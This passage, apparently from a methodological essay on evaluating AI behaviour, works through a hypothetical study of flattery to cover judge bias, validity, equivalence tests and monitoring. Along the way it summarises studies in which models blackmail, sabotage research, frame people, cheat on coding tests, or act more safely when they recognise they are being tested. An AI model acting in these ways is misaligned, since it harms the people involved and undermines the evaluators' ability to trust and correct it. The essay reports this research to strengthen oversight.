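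The weight λ lies between 0 and 1, and the method sets it higher when the judge's scores track people's scores closely. Suppose the judge's scores fall by 0.4 over the whole suite and by 0.5 in the sample, where people's scores fall by 0.3. With a λ of 1, the corrected fall is 0.3 + (0.4 − 0.5), or 0.2.

Arawjo (2026), in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, provides this method in evalstats, a free Python tool for small evaluations. The tool also chooses suitable confidence intervals and tests. Arawjo gives these rules for the human labels:

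- Label at least 30 items per model. The tool refuses to report a corrected result with fewer than 15.
- Choose the items at random, and label both models' transcripts for the same scenarios.
- Never use the labelled items to improve the judge's instructions, because the judge would then look more accurate on them than it is elsewhere.
- Apply the correction however well the judge agrees with people.

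Arawjo has a good example of why the last rule matters. Six language-model judges scored 860 essays by students learning English, on four topics. Their averaged scores had a kappa of 0.66 with trained raters' scores, where 1 is perfect agreement and researchers usually call anything above 0.6 "substantial". The judges' scores differed significantly between topics (p = 0.0002), and three of the six pairs of topics differed significantly. But the trained raters' scores for the same 860 essays showed no significant difference (p = 0.47). The judges had overrated essays on one topic by 0.15 points and underrated those on another by 0.06. After the judges' scores were corrected using 30 human labels per topic, the test found no significant difference either.

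Agreement coefficients miss such a bias because it is tiny compared with the differences between good and bad essays. In Arawjo's simulations of five-point ratings, false positives were most common when agreement was between 0.80 and 0.90, which researchers call "almost perfect". This is probably because even a small bias becomes statistically significant when the judge's ratings have little random noise.

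A biased judge can also hide a real improvement. In a simulated example, a new prompt made a model's answers shorter and better by 1.5 points out of 25, but the judge favoured longer answers and scored the new ones 0.08 points lower. Correcting for this bias with 15 labels per version gave an estimated gain of 1.43 points. Training against flattery could easily shorten answers too, so the same bias could hide its effect.

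The correction has a cost in precision. Arawjo gives a formula for how many human-labelled items a mixed design is worth:

effective labels = labels / [1 − ρ² × (1 − labels / all items)]

Here ρ is the correlation between people's scores and the judge's. For a before-and-after comparison, it is the correlation between the *changes* in those scores. Arawjo advises using only the human labels if ρ² is below 0.2. The judge becomes worthwhile when ρ² is about 0.4.

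Suppose ρ² is 0.6 for the invented judge and people label 30 of the 100 scenarios. Combined with the judge's scores, those labels give about as much precision as 52 labelled scenarios would alone. If people's scores vary as much as the judge's, the minimal detectable change rises from 0.35 to about 0.49, so a drop of 0.4 is no longer detectable. The judge's scores alone can show that flattery fell as this judge measures it, but showing that it fell as people measure it takes more data. With the 200 scenarios the developer is considering for its next study, labelling 60 would bring the minimal detectable change back to 0.35, but people would have to read 120 transcripts, two per scenario.

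### A rubric that misses the trait

Human labels won't reveal a gap in the judge's rubric if the human graders use a rubric with the same gap. Suppose the flattery rubric lists compliments and exaggerated praise but doesn't mention giving in when the user pushes back. If retraining removes the compliments but the model still gives in, the judge's scores and the human graders' scores will both fall. The human graders should therefore also answer a plain question without seeing the rubric, such as which of two replies is more flattering.

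A judge can also overlook changes that its instructions do cover. In *A Judge Should Know What Changed*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested how well seven judges could tell whether scientific claims went beyond their evidence. The researchers made small edits to the claims. Some edits made a claim too broad or too confident, which should have changed the verdict, and others changed only the formatting, tone or word order. Three people who didn't know which version had been edited decided which edits mattered.

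The seven judges kept their verdict on 94.5% of the irrelevant edits but changed it on only 31.9% of the relevant ones. Most tests of judges measure only the first figure, and a judge that gave every transcript a 3 would score 100% on it. Claude Haiku 4.5 did best, changing its verdict on 56% of the relevant edits, and Llama 4 Scout did worst, at 9%. Most of the judges were small, cheap models, so a stronger one might do better.

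The judges caught 44.5% of edits that strengthened a quantifier, such as changing "some" to "all", but only 21% of those that removed a hedge. This is a bad sign for judging flattery, because the difference between honest encouragement and flattery is often the difference between "this could work" and "this will work".

The invented developer can run the same test on its own judge. It takes 30 transcripts and writes two versions of each, one with slightly more flattery and one with only the layout or word order changed. The first should score higher than the original by more than regrading noise, and the second should score about the same. People need to check that the first edit added flattery and that the second kept the meaning. Chen and colleagues tried padding sentences with phrases like "as is well known", but their annotators thought 67% of the padded sentences in the first batch made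 a different claim.

### A different scale or a different trait

When a judge and people disagree, the judge may be measuring the same trait on another scale or measuring something else. Choi, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing the Reliability of LLM-as-a-Judge via Item Response Theory*, use a model from educational testing to tell these apart. It assumes that each item has an underlying quality θ, and that the probability of a score of k or higher is:

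P(score ≥ k) = 1 / (1 + exp(−α × (θ − βₖ)))

The threshold βₖ is the quality at which the judge has a 50% chance of giving a score of k or more, so a lenient judge has low thresholds. The parameter α is how sharply the judge's scores respond to quality.

Choi and colleagues first check whether a judge is consistent by adding typing errors, line breaks and synonyms to its instructions. They recommend comparing the judge with people only if it passes. None of their seven judges was consistent on every criterion. More detailed instructions made the judges less sensitive to wording. A five-point scale was somewhat more reliable than a three-point one, but a seven-point scale did not consistently improve reliability further.

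When the judges rated the coherence of text summaries, their estimates of quality rose steadily with the human scores, though at a different rate, so rescaling could fix much of the disagreement. For edited images, however, their estimates of quality levelled off or fell as human scores rose. The judges' reliability on the image tasks was 0.80 to 0.96, but their correlation with human scores was close to zero, so they were consistently measuring something other than what people meant by quality.

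Lin's study shows how much results can depend on how a rater uses the scale. It combined 11 open models with different prompts and scoring rules to create 880 raters for 189 interviews, and the choice of model explained almost three times as much of the variance in scores as differences between patients did. Two typical raters were almost equally good at ranking patients by severity, but one would flag 24 people in 100 and the other 80, because the second scored everyone higher. An elicitation rate with a fixed cut-off of 7 could likewise rise because the judge scores everything higher, even if the model's behaviour has not changed.

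Lin then used 40 labelled patients to reset each rater's cut-off. Average accuracy rose from 61% to 75%, and the chance that two raters disagreed about a patient fell from 40% to 20%. The remaining disagreement arose because the raters ranked patients differently, which no cut-off can change. The adjustments didn't always carry over to new data. In a second set of interviews, subtracting each rater's earlier average error cut the median share of patients flagged from 51% to 23%, which was below the 34% who screened positive on their own questionnaires. A developer should therefore check its calibration again whenever the model or the suite changes.

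### Two examples of human validation

Gupta and colleagues labelled 40 transcripts by hand for Bloom and compared their scores with those of 11 judge models. Claude Opus 4.1's ranking of the transcripts was closest to the researchers' ranking, with a correlation of 0.86, followed by Claude Sonnet 4.5's with 0.75. Opus and the researchers agreed most often on very low and very high scores, which matters most when the result is the share of transcripts that score past a cut-off. The researchers read the few transcripts on which they strongly disagreed with Opus and found no systematic error. They note that they had refined the judge's instructions using these two models' mistakes, which probably helped both models.

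More developers should do at least this much. But the 40 transcripts covered 12 behaviours, and three or four transcripts per behaviour are too few to show whether the judge scores any one of them well. A rank correlation also stays the same if the judge scores everything a point too high. And the check doesn't compare the judge's errors on two versions of a model, which is what a before-and-after study needs.

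Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) came closer to this check in *Harmful Content Is Not Enough*. They put harmful advice into a model's prompt, either as earlier answers for it to continue or as documents to consult, and counted how often it then misbehaved on unrelated questions. Two people labelled 320 replies, 80 from each of four conditions, without knowing the condition or the judge's verdict, and a third person settled their six disagreements. Against these labels, the judge's sensitivity was 85.1% and its specificity 98.9%. For financial advice, people found misbehaviour in 31.3% of replies when the advice appeared as earlier answers and in none when it appeared as documents, while the judge found 27.5% and none. The human labels therefore confirmed the contrast, which the judge had slightly understated.

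Liu and colleagues also tested whether the judge was as accurate in their other experiments. One further person labelled 80 replies from those experiments. All 14 replies that the judge had flagged were misaligned, but so were 20 that it had missed. In one group, where the researchers had told a Gemini model to continue the harmful pattern, the person flagged all 11 replies and the judge only 2. These figures show that a judge validated in one condition can fail in another, but they don't measure the judge's overall sensitivity, because the sample was chosen to include many difficult cases.

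All 20 misses came from conditions designed to cause misbehaviour, so the judge had understated the effects that Liu and colleagues reported. A developer trying to show an improvement can't assume that the judge's errors will also understate the effect. If the judge misses a larger share of the retrained model's flattery than of the original model's, the improvement looks larger than it is. The labelled sample therefore has to include transcripts from the retrained model, and the labellers shouldn't know which model produced them.

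Estimating the judge's sensitivity takes many labels, because only the truly flattering transcripts count. The 320 replies in the first audit included 47 misaligned ones, and the 95% confidence interval for the judge's sensitivity ran from 73% to 95%. To estimate a sensitivity of 85% to within 10 percentage points, the invented developer would need about 49 severely flattering transcripts from each model. If 10% of transcripts are severely flattering, people would have to read about 490 per model, compared with 60 to correct the average score.

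## Checking that the change extends beyond the test

Even if the judge is sound and the invented developer's average flattery score really fell from 3.2 to 2.8, the model may have improved only on the kinds of material in the test. If the retraining data consisted of business plans and poems much like those in the 100 scenarios, the model could have learned to criticise business plans and poems while still flattering people about everything else.

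Psychologists say a test has *construct validity* when it measures the trait it is supposed to measure. *Measurement Without Validity* (2026) sets out the evidence that an AI evaluation needs. The test should cover the whole trait, not just the part that is easy to score. Its scores should agree with an outside criterion, such as the verdicts of the developer's panel of readers. They should also correlate with other measures of the same trait, but not with measures of unrelated traits.

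### New scenarios by other authors

Anthropic has published a clear case of training that improved a test without improving much else. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, used three fictional tests in which a model working on its own can pursue its goal by blackmailing someone, sabotaging research or framing someone for a crime. Claude Sonnet 4 did so 22% of the time on average. They then fine-tuned it on different datasets, measured in tokens (words or parts of words):

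| Training data | Tokens | Misbehaviour on the three tests |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 22% |
| Temptations like those in the tests, with only good responses kept | 30 million | 15% |
| The same kind of temptations, with responses that reason about ethics | 30 million | 3% |
| A larger set of the same kind | 85 million | About 1% |
| Advice to users who face an ethical dilemma | 3 million | About 1% |

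The last two models did equally well on these tests but differed on a separate automated audit that covers many kinds of misbehaviour. Training on the temptations did not reduce misbehaviour in the audit, and the model trained on advice did best. Kutasov and colleagues consider training on near-copies of a test risky because it makes misalignment harder to detect without removing much of it.

The same score can mean different things for different models. Anthropic's *Teaching Claude why* reports that every Claude model since Haiku 4.5 has had a perfect score on the blackmail test, where Opus 4 blackmailed up to 96% of the time. But Anthropic had trained Haiku 4.5 and Sonnet 4.5 on temptations like those in the test. Sonnet 4.5 almost never resorted to blackmail, yet it misbehaved in unfamiliar situations much more often than Opus 4.5, which had not had that training.

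Anthropic wrote both the training data and the audit, so the two may share blind spots. The invented developer can avoid this by asking outsiders to write 100 new scenarios from the definition of flattery alone, without seeing the training data or the old suite. Making small edits to old scenarios is an easier check. In one of Anthropic's tests, Sonnet 4 misbehaved considerably more when the AI in the story had a name other than Claude.

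Suppose flattery falls by 0.4 on the old suite but only by 0.1 on the new one. That gap of 0.3 is too small to establish that the improvement didn't transfer. Each drop has a standard error of 0.18, so the gap has a standard error of 0.25 and would have to reach 0.5 to be detectable. Detecting a gap of 0.3 with 80% power would take about 560 scenarios in each suite. The old model's average on the new suite should also be close to 3.2, so that the two drops are comparable.

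### A second kind of measurement

New scenarios graded with the same rubric can repeat the old suite's mistakes, so the developer also needs a different kind of measure. The developer could compare the probabilities the model assigns to prewritten honest and flattering answers. It could also test whether people make better decisions after talking to the new model, as Conlon and Schwardmann did.

Asking the model about itself is easier but reveals little. *Strangers to Themselves* (2026) compared models' predictions of their own behaviour with what they did. A model's answers about capable AI agents in general predicted its behaviour as well as its answers about itself did, and other models' answers about themselves predicted it even better.

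Another problem with personality questionnaires is that many models favour one end of the scale whatever the question is. Meyer, Garcia and Wulff (2026) demonstrated this with 56 models in *Apparent Psychological Profiles of Large Language Models are Largely a Measurement Artifact*. People who agree that they worry about things tend to disagree that they keep their cool. Among 20,993 people, the average answers to these two kinds of question had a correlation of −0.82. Among the models, it was +0.68 because of this bias. Meyer and colleagues attribute 81% to 90% of the variation between models to the bias, compared with 9% to 16% among people. It was weaker in the most capable models but didn't disappear.

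The standard remedy is to include questions on which the trait and the bias have opposite effects. A flattery evaluation can similarly show the model both excellent and flawed work and measure how much it praises each. A model that has become less flattering should praise the flawed work less and the excellent work as much as before. If praise falls equally for both, the model has probably become colder rather than more honest.

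Consistent answers don't prove that training has produced the intended trait either. Rajput, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation Drift in LLM Personality Induction*, fine-tuned five models on about 2,100 personal essays, each labelled with its author's personality profile (high or low on each of five traits). The models then answered a questionnaire in the role of each of the 32 possible profiles. Fine-tuning reduced the variance of the answers by roughly 15% to 33% in the four models for which the paper reports variances.

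But no model reproduced more than 3 of the 32 profiles, when guessing would get 1 right on average. Only Gemma 7B got 3 right, and that was before fine-tuning. Afterwards it got 1 or 2. If every trait were a coin toss, about 8% of models would get at least 3 right, so one such result among some 30 combinations of model and training method is unsurprising. The study trained each combination only once, but there is little sign of an effect that more runs might confirm. Lower variance normally means a smaller minimal detectable change, so a developer who looked only at precision would think the questionnaire had become more useful.

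### A comparison model with irrelevant training

Almost any fine-tuning can shift behaviour, so the developer also needs to train a copy of the old model for just as long on something unrelated to flattery, such as ordinary answers to cooking questions.

Suppose the cooking data lower the average flattery score from 3.2 to 3.0. The model trained against flattery, at 2.8, is then only 0.2 points better than the model trained on cooking data, which is less than the minimal detectable change of 0.35. A developer who compared each retrained model with the original would detect the 0.4-point drop from the anti-flattery data but not the 0.2-point drop from the cooking data, and might wrongly attribute the whole 0.4-point improvement to the anti-flattery data. The developer should compare the two retrained models directly, using several training runs of each.

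Kutasov and colleagues ran something close to this control. As the last step in preparing their advice data, they had Claude rewrite each answer to fit Anthropic's constitution, a statement of how Claude should behave. When they left this step out, the trained model misbehaved 19% of the time instead of about 1%. Fine-tuning on advice conversations without the rewriting therefore accounts for only about 3 of the 21 percentage points of improvement. This control is stricter than cooking answers would be, because the unrewritten answers were already ethical advice.

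Kutasov and colleagues' experiments with fictional stories have a weaker control. Training on stories about well-behaved AIs reduced misbehaviour, but the comparison model skipped that stage instead of training on the same number of unrelated stories. They say they are unsure which features of the stories matter, and that any stories about kind and ethical AIs might work.

### Models given the trait on purpose

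A developer can check that its suite detects flattery by making a model flatter more and seeing whether the score rises. Gupta and colleagues tested Bloom this way with ten habits, including flattery. For each habit, they ran 50 rollouts with an instruction to show it and 50 without, and repeated this three times. Neither the judge nor the model that ran the conversations saw the instruction. Bloom distinguished the two versions for nine of the ten habits.

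Self-promotion was the exception, because the unaltered model already promoted itself about as often as the altered one. The result therefore does not show whether Bloom can detect a real difference in self-promotion. An instruction *not* to self-promote might have created one.

The nine successes were also easier to achieve than they sound. The hidden instructions used the same descriptions of the habits that Bloom used to write its scenarios, so the altered models showed exactly the behaviour the test was designed to detect. A mild habit picked up in training would be harder to detect.

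Altered models can also show whether a rubric measures different traits separately. *Does Capability Transfer to Subjective Behavior* (2026) used deliberately flawed versions of Claude Sonnet 4.6 to test a rubric for emotional support. A version designed to be emotionally flat scored 1 out of 10 for *advice restraint* because it kept listing medical facts to a frightened user who had asked for comfort. The low score is understandable, but a fall on this scale doesn't necessarily show that a model has become pushier with advice.

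A more informative test instructs models to show the trait at several strengths. Romero-Alvarado and colleagues gave twelve models seven graded instructions for each of four traits: preferring red to blue, risk aversion, introversion, and answering questions beyond one's knowledge. The correlation between the instructed and measured levels was at least 0.9 in 37 of the 48 combinations of model and trait, but only four models reached 0.9 for introversion. The lowest correlation was 0.12. A low correlation can mean that the model ignored the instruction or that the test missed the change, and someone has to read the answers to find out which.

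*A Battery for AI Propensity Measurement* (Romero, Li and colleagues, 2026) has since provided questions for 28 traits, each set in ten contexts such as financial advice and cybersecurity. The traits do not include flattery. Every question comes with the range of trait levels that should lead to the right answer. A model that had not seen these ranges reproduced them exactly for 30.5% of the questions and came within one level at both ends for 83.2%. This checks the questions but does not show how well they measure any AI system.

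The hypothetical developer could instruct its old model to flatter at five levels of intensity and have blinded readers confirm that the levels differ. The suite score should rise at every step. Some of the steps should be only about 0.5 points, the minimal important difference, because a suite that can distinguish extreme flattery from none may still miss a change of that size.

### Whether the model recognises the test

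A model that recognises a test may behave better than it would with real users. This *evaluation awareness* can distort a before-and-after comparison if the retrained model recognises the test more often. Suppose the old model recognises 10% of the flattery scenarios and the new one 30%, and recognition lowers a score by 1.5 points. The extra recognition would then account for 0.3 of the 0.4-point drop. Training on thousands of staged temptations could plausibly teach a model to recognise them, which might be one reason the training didn't carry over in Anthropic's audit.

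The simplest measure is how often a model mentions that it is being tested, but this misses many cases in which a model recognises a test without saying so. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) cites a UK AI Security Institute comparison of two Claude models. When asked afterwards, Opus 4.6 identified evaluations 45.5% of the time, up from 12.5% for Opus 4.5. But Opus 4.6 raised the possibility unprompted only 2.3% of the time, down from 11.0% for Opus 4.5.

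Researchers also look for signs in a model's internal activity that it recognises a test, though *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) cautions that the format of the prompt can produce misleading signals. It also mentions an outside evaluator who declined to give a verdict on a leading model's alignment because the model so often said it was being tested. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026) compared different measures of this recognition across 37 models and found that only one of 15 correlations between them was significant, so a low value on one measure is weak evidence that a model doesn't recognise tests.

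To make the tests in Petri 2.0 harder to recognise, Anthropic added a classifier that has the auditor rewrite implausible messages, and gave the scenarios more concrete detail. Together, these changes produced a median reduction of 47.3% in how often Claude models voiced awareness of being tested. The classifier alone produced a reduction of 37.2%, and the new scenarios alone 21.7%. The models took fewer drastic actions, probably because they overlooked the temptations, but most otherwise misbehaved about as much as before. This is mildly reassuring, but the models may have recognised the tests without saying so.

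In *Measuring and improving coding audit realism with deployment resources*, Kissane, MacDiarmid and Roger (2026) measured realism by showing a judge a test transcript next to a real one and asking it to pick out the test. This measure doesn't depend on what the tested model says. The *realism win rate* is how often the judge picks the wrong transcript, so 50% would mean that it can't tell them apart. Giving Petri's auditor real system prompts, tool definitions and code raised the rate from 4.6% to 32.8% in programming tasks that tempted the model to cheat.

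Claude Sonnet 4.5 did not cheat significantly more or less in the more realistic tests. But the study ran only 50 audits per condition, so it could easily have missed a change. If the model cheated in about half of them, the study would have had an 80% chance of detecting a difference only if it was at least about 28 percentage points. An older model, Sonnet 3.7, cheated slightly more in the realistic tests, but the margin of error was large.

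Some scenarios look like tests even when their materials are real. In one where the model could prevent its own shutdown, the realism win rate stayed near zero with the real materials alone. Rewriting the scenario raised it to 15.0%, and combining the rewrite with the real materials raised it to 19.3%. Sonnet 4.5 also mistook some real conversations for tests, particularly harmful or strange ones. Kissane and colleagues failed to make ordinary chat tests more realistic, which is a problem for a suite that tests for flattery.

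*Improving Evaluation Realism with Inference-Time Compute and Deployment Scaffolds* (2026) runs the tested model inside the software it would normally work in, such as Claude Code. A second method, which also works for chat, has the tested model criticise the auditor's messages so the auditor can improve them. With this method, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.8 behaved slightly worse, including more unprompted sycophancy, while GPT-5.5 behaved slightly better. A more realistic suite can therefore change a flattery score, and the direction may depend on the model.

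The hypothetical developer should run both models on a more realistic version of its suite and see whether the drop stays the same. It could also exclude conversations in which a model seems to recognise that it is being tested. When Gupta and colleagues tested whether Sonnet 4.5 favours itself, they removed such conversations along with unrealistic and invalid ones, and the measured rate rose slightly. The developer would have to remove each affected scenario for both models, so that it compares them on the same scenarios.

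### Whether a disposition is more than a list of behaviours

A sceptic could accept all these checks and still object that the word "disposition" adds nothing to a list of what a model does in each kind of situation. *Propensity Inference* (2026) takes a similar approach. It uses features of the situation, such as whether an unauthorised action would be effective, to predict when models will take such actions, without an explicit account of the model's beliefs or goals. The paper describes its method as behaviourist, but treats this as a limitation. It also reports that it is difficult to combine results from different environments into one comparison between models, as a sceptic would expect.

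Other evidence supports the same conclusion. Meyer and colleagues conclude that models' apparent psychological profiles depend on the questions used to measure them. In *EigenBench*, the prompted persona mattered almost four times as much as the underlying model.

Dispositions are meant to help predict behaviour in situations nobody has tested. Romero-Alvarado and colleagues used the abilities each question requires to predict whether a model would answer it correctly, then added the tendencies that help or hinder a correct answer. On benchmarks left out of the training data, adding tendencies improved predictions for 10 of 12 models, but the average gain was only 0.019 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Predictions did not improve significantly on new questions from benchmarks that were in the training data.

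Kutasov and colleagues' result is stronger evidence that a model's behaviours are connected. If the behaviours were unrelated, there would be little reason to expect practice in giving ethical advice to stop a model from blackmailing people. But their other result, in which training on temptations barely affected behaviour elsewhere, shows that behaviours that look alike can change separately. How far a disposition extends probably varies by trait, so a developer has to test this for flattery specifically.

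The thresholds mean different things under the two views. If flattery is a disposition, the 100 scenarios are a sample of the situations in which it could appear, so the minimal detectable change has to include the error from the choice of scenarios, which makes it 0.35. A drop larger than the minimal important difference of 0.5 should also show up in scenarios written by other people. If it doesn't, the suite was measuring something narrower than flattery.

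The sceptic sees the score as an average of separate behaviours, weighted by how many scenarios of each kind the developer included. On this view, the minimal detectable change of 0.31 applies only to these scenarios, and the result can't be generalised to other situations. A small drop in flattery about medical symptoms may matter more than a large drop in flattery about poems, so a minimal important difference makes sense only if the mix of scenarios reflects real use or the developer sets a separate one for each kind of situation.

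The developer can avoid taking sides on whether models have dispositions by stating its claim as a prediction, for example that the new model will score at least 0.3 points lower on scenarios written by outsiders. People on both sides would test that prediction in the same way.

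## Reaching a verdict and reporting it

The hypothetical developer's first study compared two checkpoints. Flattery fell by 0.4 points, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.05 to 0.75. The panel of readers had put the minimal important difference (MID) at 0.5 points, so the model had changed, but perhaps not by enough to matter. The developer now tests its training recipe by training eight checkpoints on answers with the flattery edited out and eight on ordinary answers, then running all sixteen through the same 100 scenarios. The difference between the two recipes' averages has a standard error of 0.143 points.

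### Three tests with one interval

The developer can use the confidence interval for three different tests:

- In the ordinary significance test, it checks whether the 95% interval excludes zero. If so, the recipes differ.
- In a *minimum-effect test*, it checks whether the whole 95% interval lies beyond the MID. If so, the difference is large enough to matter.
- In an *equivalence test*, it checks whether the whole 90% interval lies between −0.5 and 0.5. If so, the difference is negligible.

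Riesthuis and Cribbie illustrate these tests with a hypothetical study of alcohol and eyewitness memory. A significant result shows only that drunk and sober witnesses remember different amounts. If a court would ignore a difference of less than one correctly remembered detail, the researchers need one of the other two tests.

The equivalence test uses a 90% interval because it combines two one-sided tests, each with a 5% error rate. One rules out a fall of 0.5 or more, and the other a rise of 0.5 or more. A measured fall of 0.1 is 2.8 standard errors from the first limit and 4.2 from the second. Each test requires only 1.645, so both succeed.

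The table shows three possible results of the developer's study:

| Measured fall (invented) | 95% interval | 90% interval | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.52 to 1.08 | 0.57 to 1.03 | Important |
| 0.4 | 0.12 to 0.68 | 0.17 to 0.63 | Real, but of unsettled importance |
| 0.1 | −0.18 to 0.38 | −0.13 to 0.33 | Negligible |

With a measured fall of 0.4, the true fall could be 0.2, well below the MID, or 0.6, above it. Only more data can show whether the true fall exceeds the MID. For the last verdict, we assume that the readers' threshold for an *increase* in flattery is also 0.5, though any threshold above 0.13 would give the same result.

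With enough data, a change can also be both real and negligible, because the whole interval can lie between zero and the MID.

The verdict on the fall of 0.8 depends on how the interval is calculated. The table treats the variation between training runs as known. If the developer instead estimates it from these sixteen runs, the 95% interval widens to about 0.49 to 1.11 and no longer lies wholly above 0.5. Riesthuis and Cribbie allow a 90% interval for a minimum-effect test in one direction only, which would raise the lower end to 0.55 and make the fall count as important again. Both choices are defensible, so the developer has to make them before it sees the results.

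The MID is also uncertain. The panel's confidence interval for it ran from 0.26 to 0.74. If the true MID were 0.74, it would be unclear whether the fall of 0.8 was important, and the fall of 0.4 would be negligible. If it were 0.26, the fall of 0.1 would no longer count as negligible.

### Why "not significant" doesn't mean "no change"

Suppose the developer had trained only one checkpoint with each recipe and measured the same fall of 0.4. The 95% interval would run from −0.26 to 1.06, so the result would not be significant. The data would be compatible with anything from a small rise to a fall of a whole point, twice the MID, so the right verdict would be that the study was inconclusive.

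A developer that reports "no significant regression" benefits from running small studies. Suppose an update meant to improve coding also raises flattery by 0.5 points, and the developer compares the two checkpoints on 25 scenarios. The ordinary test misses the rise 71% of the time.

The developer could instead require evidence that any rise is smaller than 0.5. Medical researchers call this a *non-inferiority test*, and it is one half of an equivalence test. The more flattering model would pass 5% of the time. With so few scenarios, even an unchanged model would pass only 40% of the time, which gives a developer that wants to release its model a reason to run a larger study.

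### Margins chosen after the results

If the developer saw an interval from −0.13 to 0.33 and then declared anything below 0.35 negligible, its equivalence test could hardly fail. Riesthuis and Cribbie suggest that some psychologists turn to equivalence tests only after an ordinary test finds no significant effect, which might explain why so few justify their margins. Riesthuis and Cribbie also reviewed published minimum-effect tests and found that researchers often did not justify their thresholds and sometimes set them after collecting the data.

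A researcher without a margin can report the tightest one the data support:

tightest margin = size of the measured change + 1.645 × standard error

For a measured fall of 0.1, this is 0.1 + 0.235, or about 0.33 points. Readers can compare that figure with whatever difference they consider important.

*Open-Weight Masked Introspection* asked eight language models whether someone had just altered their internal computation, and measured how well their answers separated altered runs from unaltered ones. The pooled score was 0.5007, where 0.5 is chance. With more than 11,000 paired trials, even a trivial effect could be statistically significant in an ordinary test, so the paper reports the tightest margin. That margin is 0.15 percentage points, and few people would call an effect that small important.

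That limit applies only to the models' yes-or-no answers, and a tight margin on one measure doesn't rule out an effect on another. One model gave the same answer every time, but its stated confidence was lower after a real alteration and separated runs with a real alteration from those without one with a score of 0.647.

The "exclusion bounds" in *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* work the same way. When the old and new judges received the same background facts, the gap between their scores changed by less than 0.143 standard deviations. A replication of another experiment had only 33 proposals, so it could not rule out effects below 0.427 standard deviations. The paper calls that result inconclusive because effects of that size could still matter.

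A margin set in advance can still be a poor one. In *The Deterministic Horizon*, Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026) tested whether encouraging language models to reason for longer helps them solve puzzles. Accuracy rose by about one percentage point, which an equivalence test with a margin of 5 points classed as negligible. But elsewhere the paper counts a gain of 5 points as support for the rival theory, so the test couldn't rule out an effect of the size that would support that theory. The test also relied on three runs at a temperature of zero, which differed only because of quirks in servers and hardware. Guo and colleagues point out both problems and call the equivalence result suggestive.

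### Monitoring a model continuously

A developer that updates its model often may want to keep checking for changes. If it ran an ordinary test on new data every week, the chance of at least one false alarm in a year would be 93%, even if the model never changed. Checking a single study repeatedly as the data come in causes a similar problem. In *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift*, one comparison looked significant after nine proposals, but the effect disappeared by the planned total of 20.

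Richter, He and colleagues (2024), in *An Auditing Test to Detect Behavioral Shift in Language Models*, offer a test that a developer can run continuously and stop at any time. It works like a gambler who starts with $1 and bets that the two models behave differently:

1. The old and new models answer the same prompt, and a scoring program rates each answer from 0 to 1.
2. A small neural network converts each rating into a number. It has learned from earlier prompts how to make the old model's numbers as much higher than the new model's as it can.
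3. The gambler's money is multiplied by (1 + old model's number − new model's number) / e^ε, where ε is the *tolerance*, the largest difference the developer is willing to ignore.
4. If the gambler has at least $20, the test reports a change. Otherwise the network learns from the new pair of ratings, and the next prompt follows.

If the models differ by no more than the tolerance, the gambler can't expect to make money, and the chance of ever reaching $20 is at most 5%. If they differ by more, the gambler's money tends to grow. At an average growth of 1% per prompt, it would reach $20 after about 300 prompts.

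Richter and colleagues tested the method on three models whose safety training they had undone to different degrees. With a tolerance of zero and up to 2,000 prompts, the test detected even the least altered versions almost 80% of the time, and it needed fewer prompts to detect larger changes. When they compared a model with itself using different random seeds, the false alarm rate stayed below 5%.

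They suggest that a development team might choose a generous tolerance, while a regulator checking that a company still runs the certified model might allow no change. Unlike an MID, the tolerance limits the distance between two whole distributions of scores, so the test can detect a model that flatters less in most conversations and far more in a few, even if its average stays the same. The invented developer could calculate this distance for the 100 pairs of checkpoints its readers have already compared, and set the tolerance at the distance where those readers began to notice a difference.

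The method also needs continued access to the old model, because both models answer every prompt. One advantage of running both is that a new version of the judge affects both sets of scores, though not necessarily equally. *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* cites a possible successor, Yitao Li's *Who Drifted* (2026), which uses a fixed set of reference items to work out whether the system or the judge has changed.

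### Many traits at once

Most developers test for more than flattery. If nothing has changed and a developer runs 30 independent tests at the 5% level, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.95³⁰, or 79%, and the average number of false alarms is 1.5. When one judge scores all the traits from the same transcripts, false alarms tend to occur together, which lowers the chance of getting at least one but leaves the average at 1.5.

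The simplest remedy, the *Bonferroni correction*, divides the 5% by the number of tests. With 30 traits, a difference would have to exceed 3.14 standard errors instead of 1.96. In the eight-run flattery study, the smallest detectable change would rise from 0.28 to 0.45 points.

A less strict method, the *Benjamini–Hochberg procedure*, limits the expected share of false alarms among the results it flags. *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* applied it to 11 results. The researcher ranks the p-values from smallest to largest and compares the first with 0.05 × 1/11, the second with 0.05 × 2/11, and so on. Every result up to the last one that meets its limit counts as significant. The new Gemma judge's apparent shift towards strictness had a p-value of 0.045, which is below the usual 0.05 threshold. But it ranked third, where the limit is 0.014, and no result with a larger p-value met its limit either,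 so the shift did not count as significant.

Both corrections make real regressions easier to miss, which is a serious drawback in safety testing. It is often better to treat uncorrected results as leads and repeat the promising ones with fresh scenarios. An unchanged trait would be flagged twice in the same direction about once in 800 attempts, so the chance of at least one such false alarm among 30 independent traits is about 4%.

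To claim that *no* trait has got worse by an important amount, a developer needs all 30 traits to pass a non-inferiority test. This requires no correction for false alarms, but if each test has 80% power, an unchanged model will pass all 30 only about 0.1% of the time. The developer therefore needs about 99% power for each trait.

### The wording of Anthropic's system cards

Anthropic publishes a system card with each new model, including the results of its automated behavioural audit. The audit of Claude Mythos Preview scored 2,300 sessions, based on about 1,150 scenarios, on roughly 30 traits, according to the outside summary *Automated Behavioral Audit*. The audit had grown by July 2026, when Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 appeared. It ran about 1,600 scenarios twice each, for about 3,200 sessions per model, and the card defines 57 measures.

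The charts show 95% confidence intervals, but Anthropic doesn't explain in the captions how it calculated them. The method matters because two runs of the same scenario aren't independent. If the scores varied as much as the invented flattery scores, the standard error of one model's average would be 0.045 points, but treating all 3,200 sessions as independent would give 0.035.

Even when each model's interval is correct, comparing the intervals is a poor way to judge the difference between models. Each interval includes the error from the choice of scenarios, which cancels out of the difference when both models are tested on the same scenarios. With the invented variances, the audit could detect a difference of about 0.07 points, but the two intervals would overlap until the models' scores were about 0.18 points apart. Anthropic could solve this by publishing an interval for each difference.

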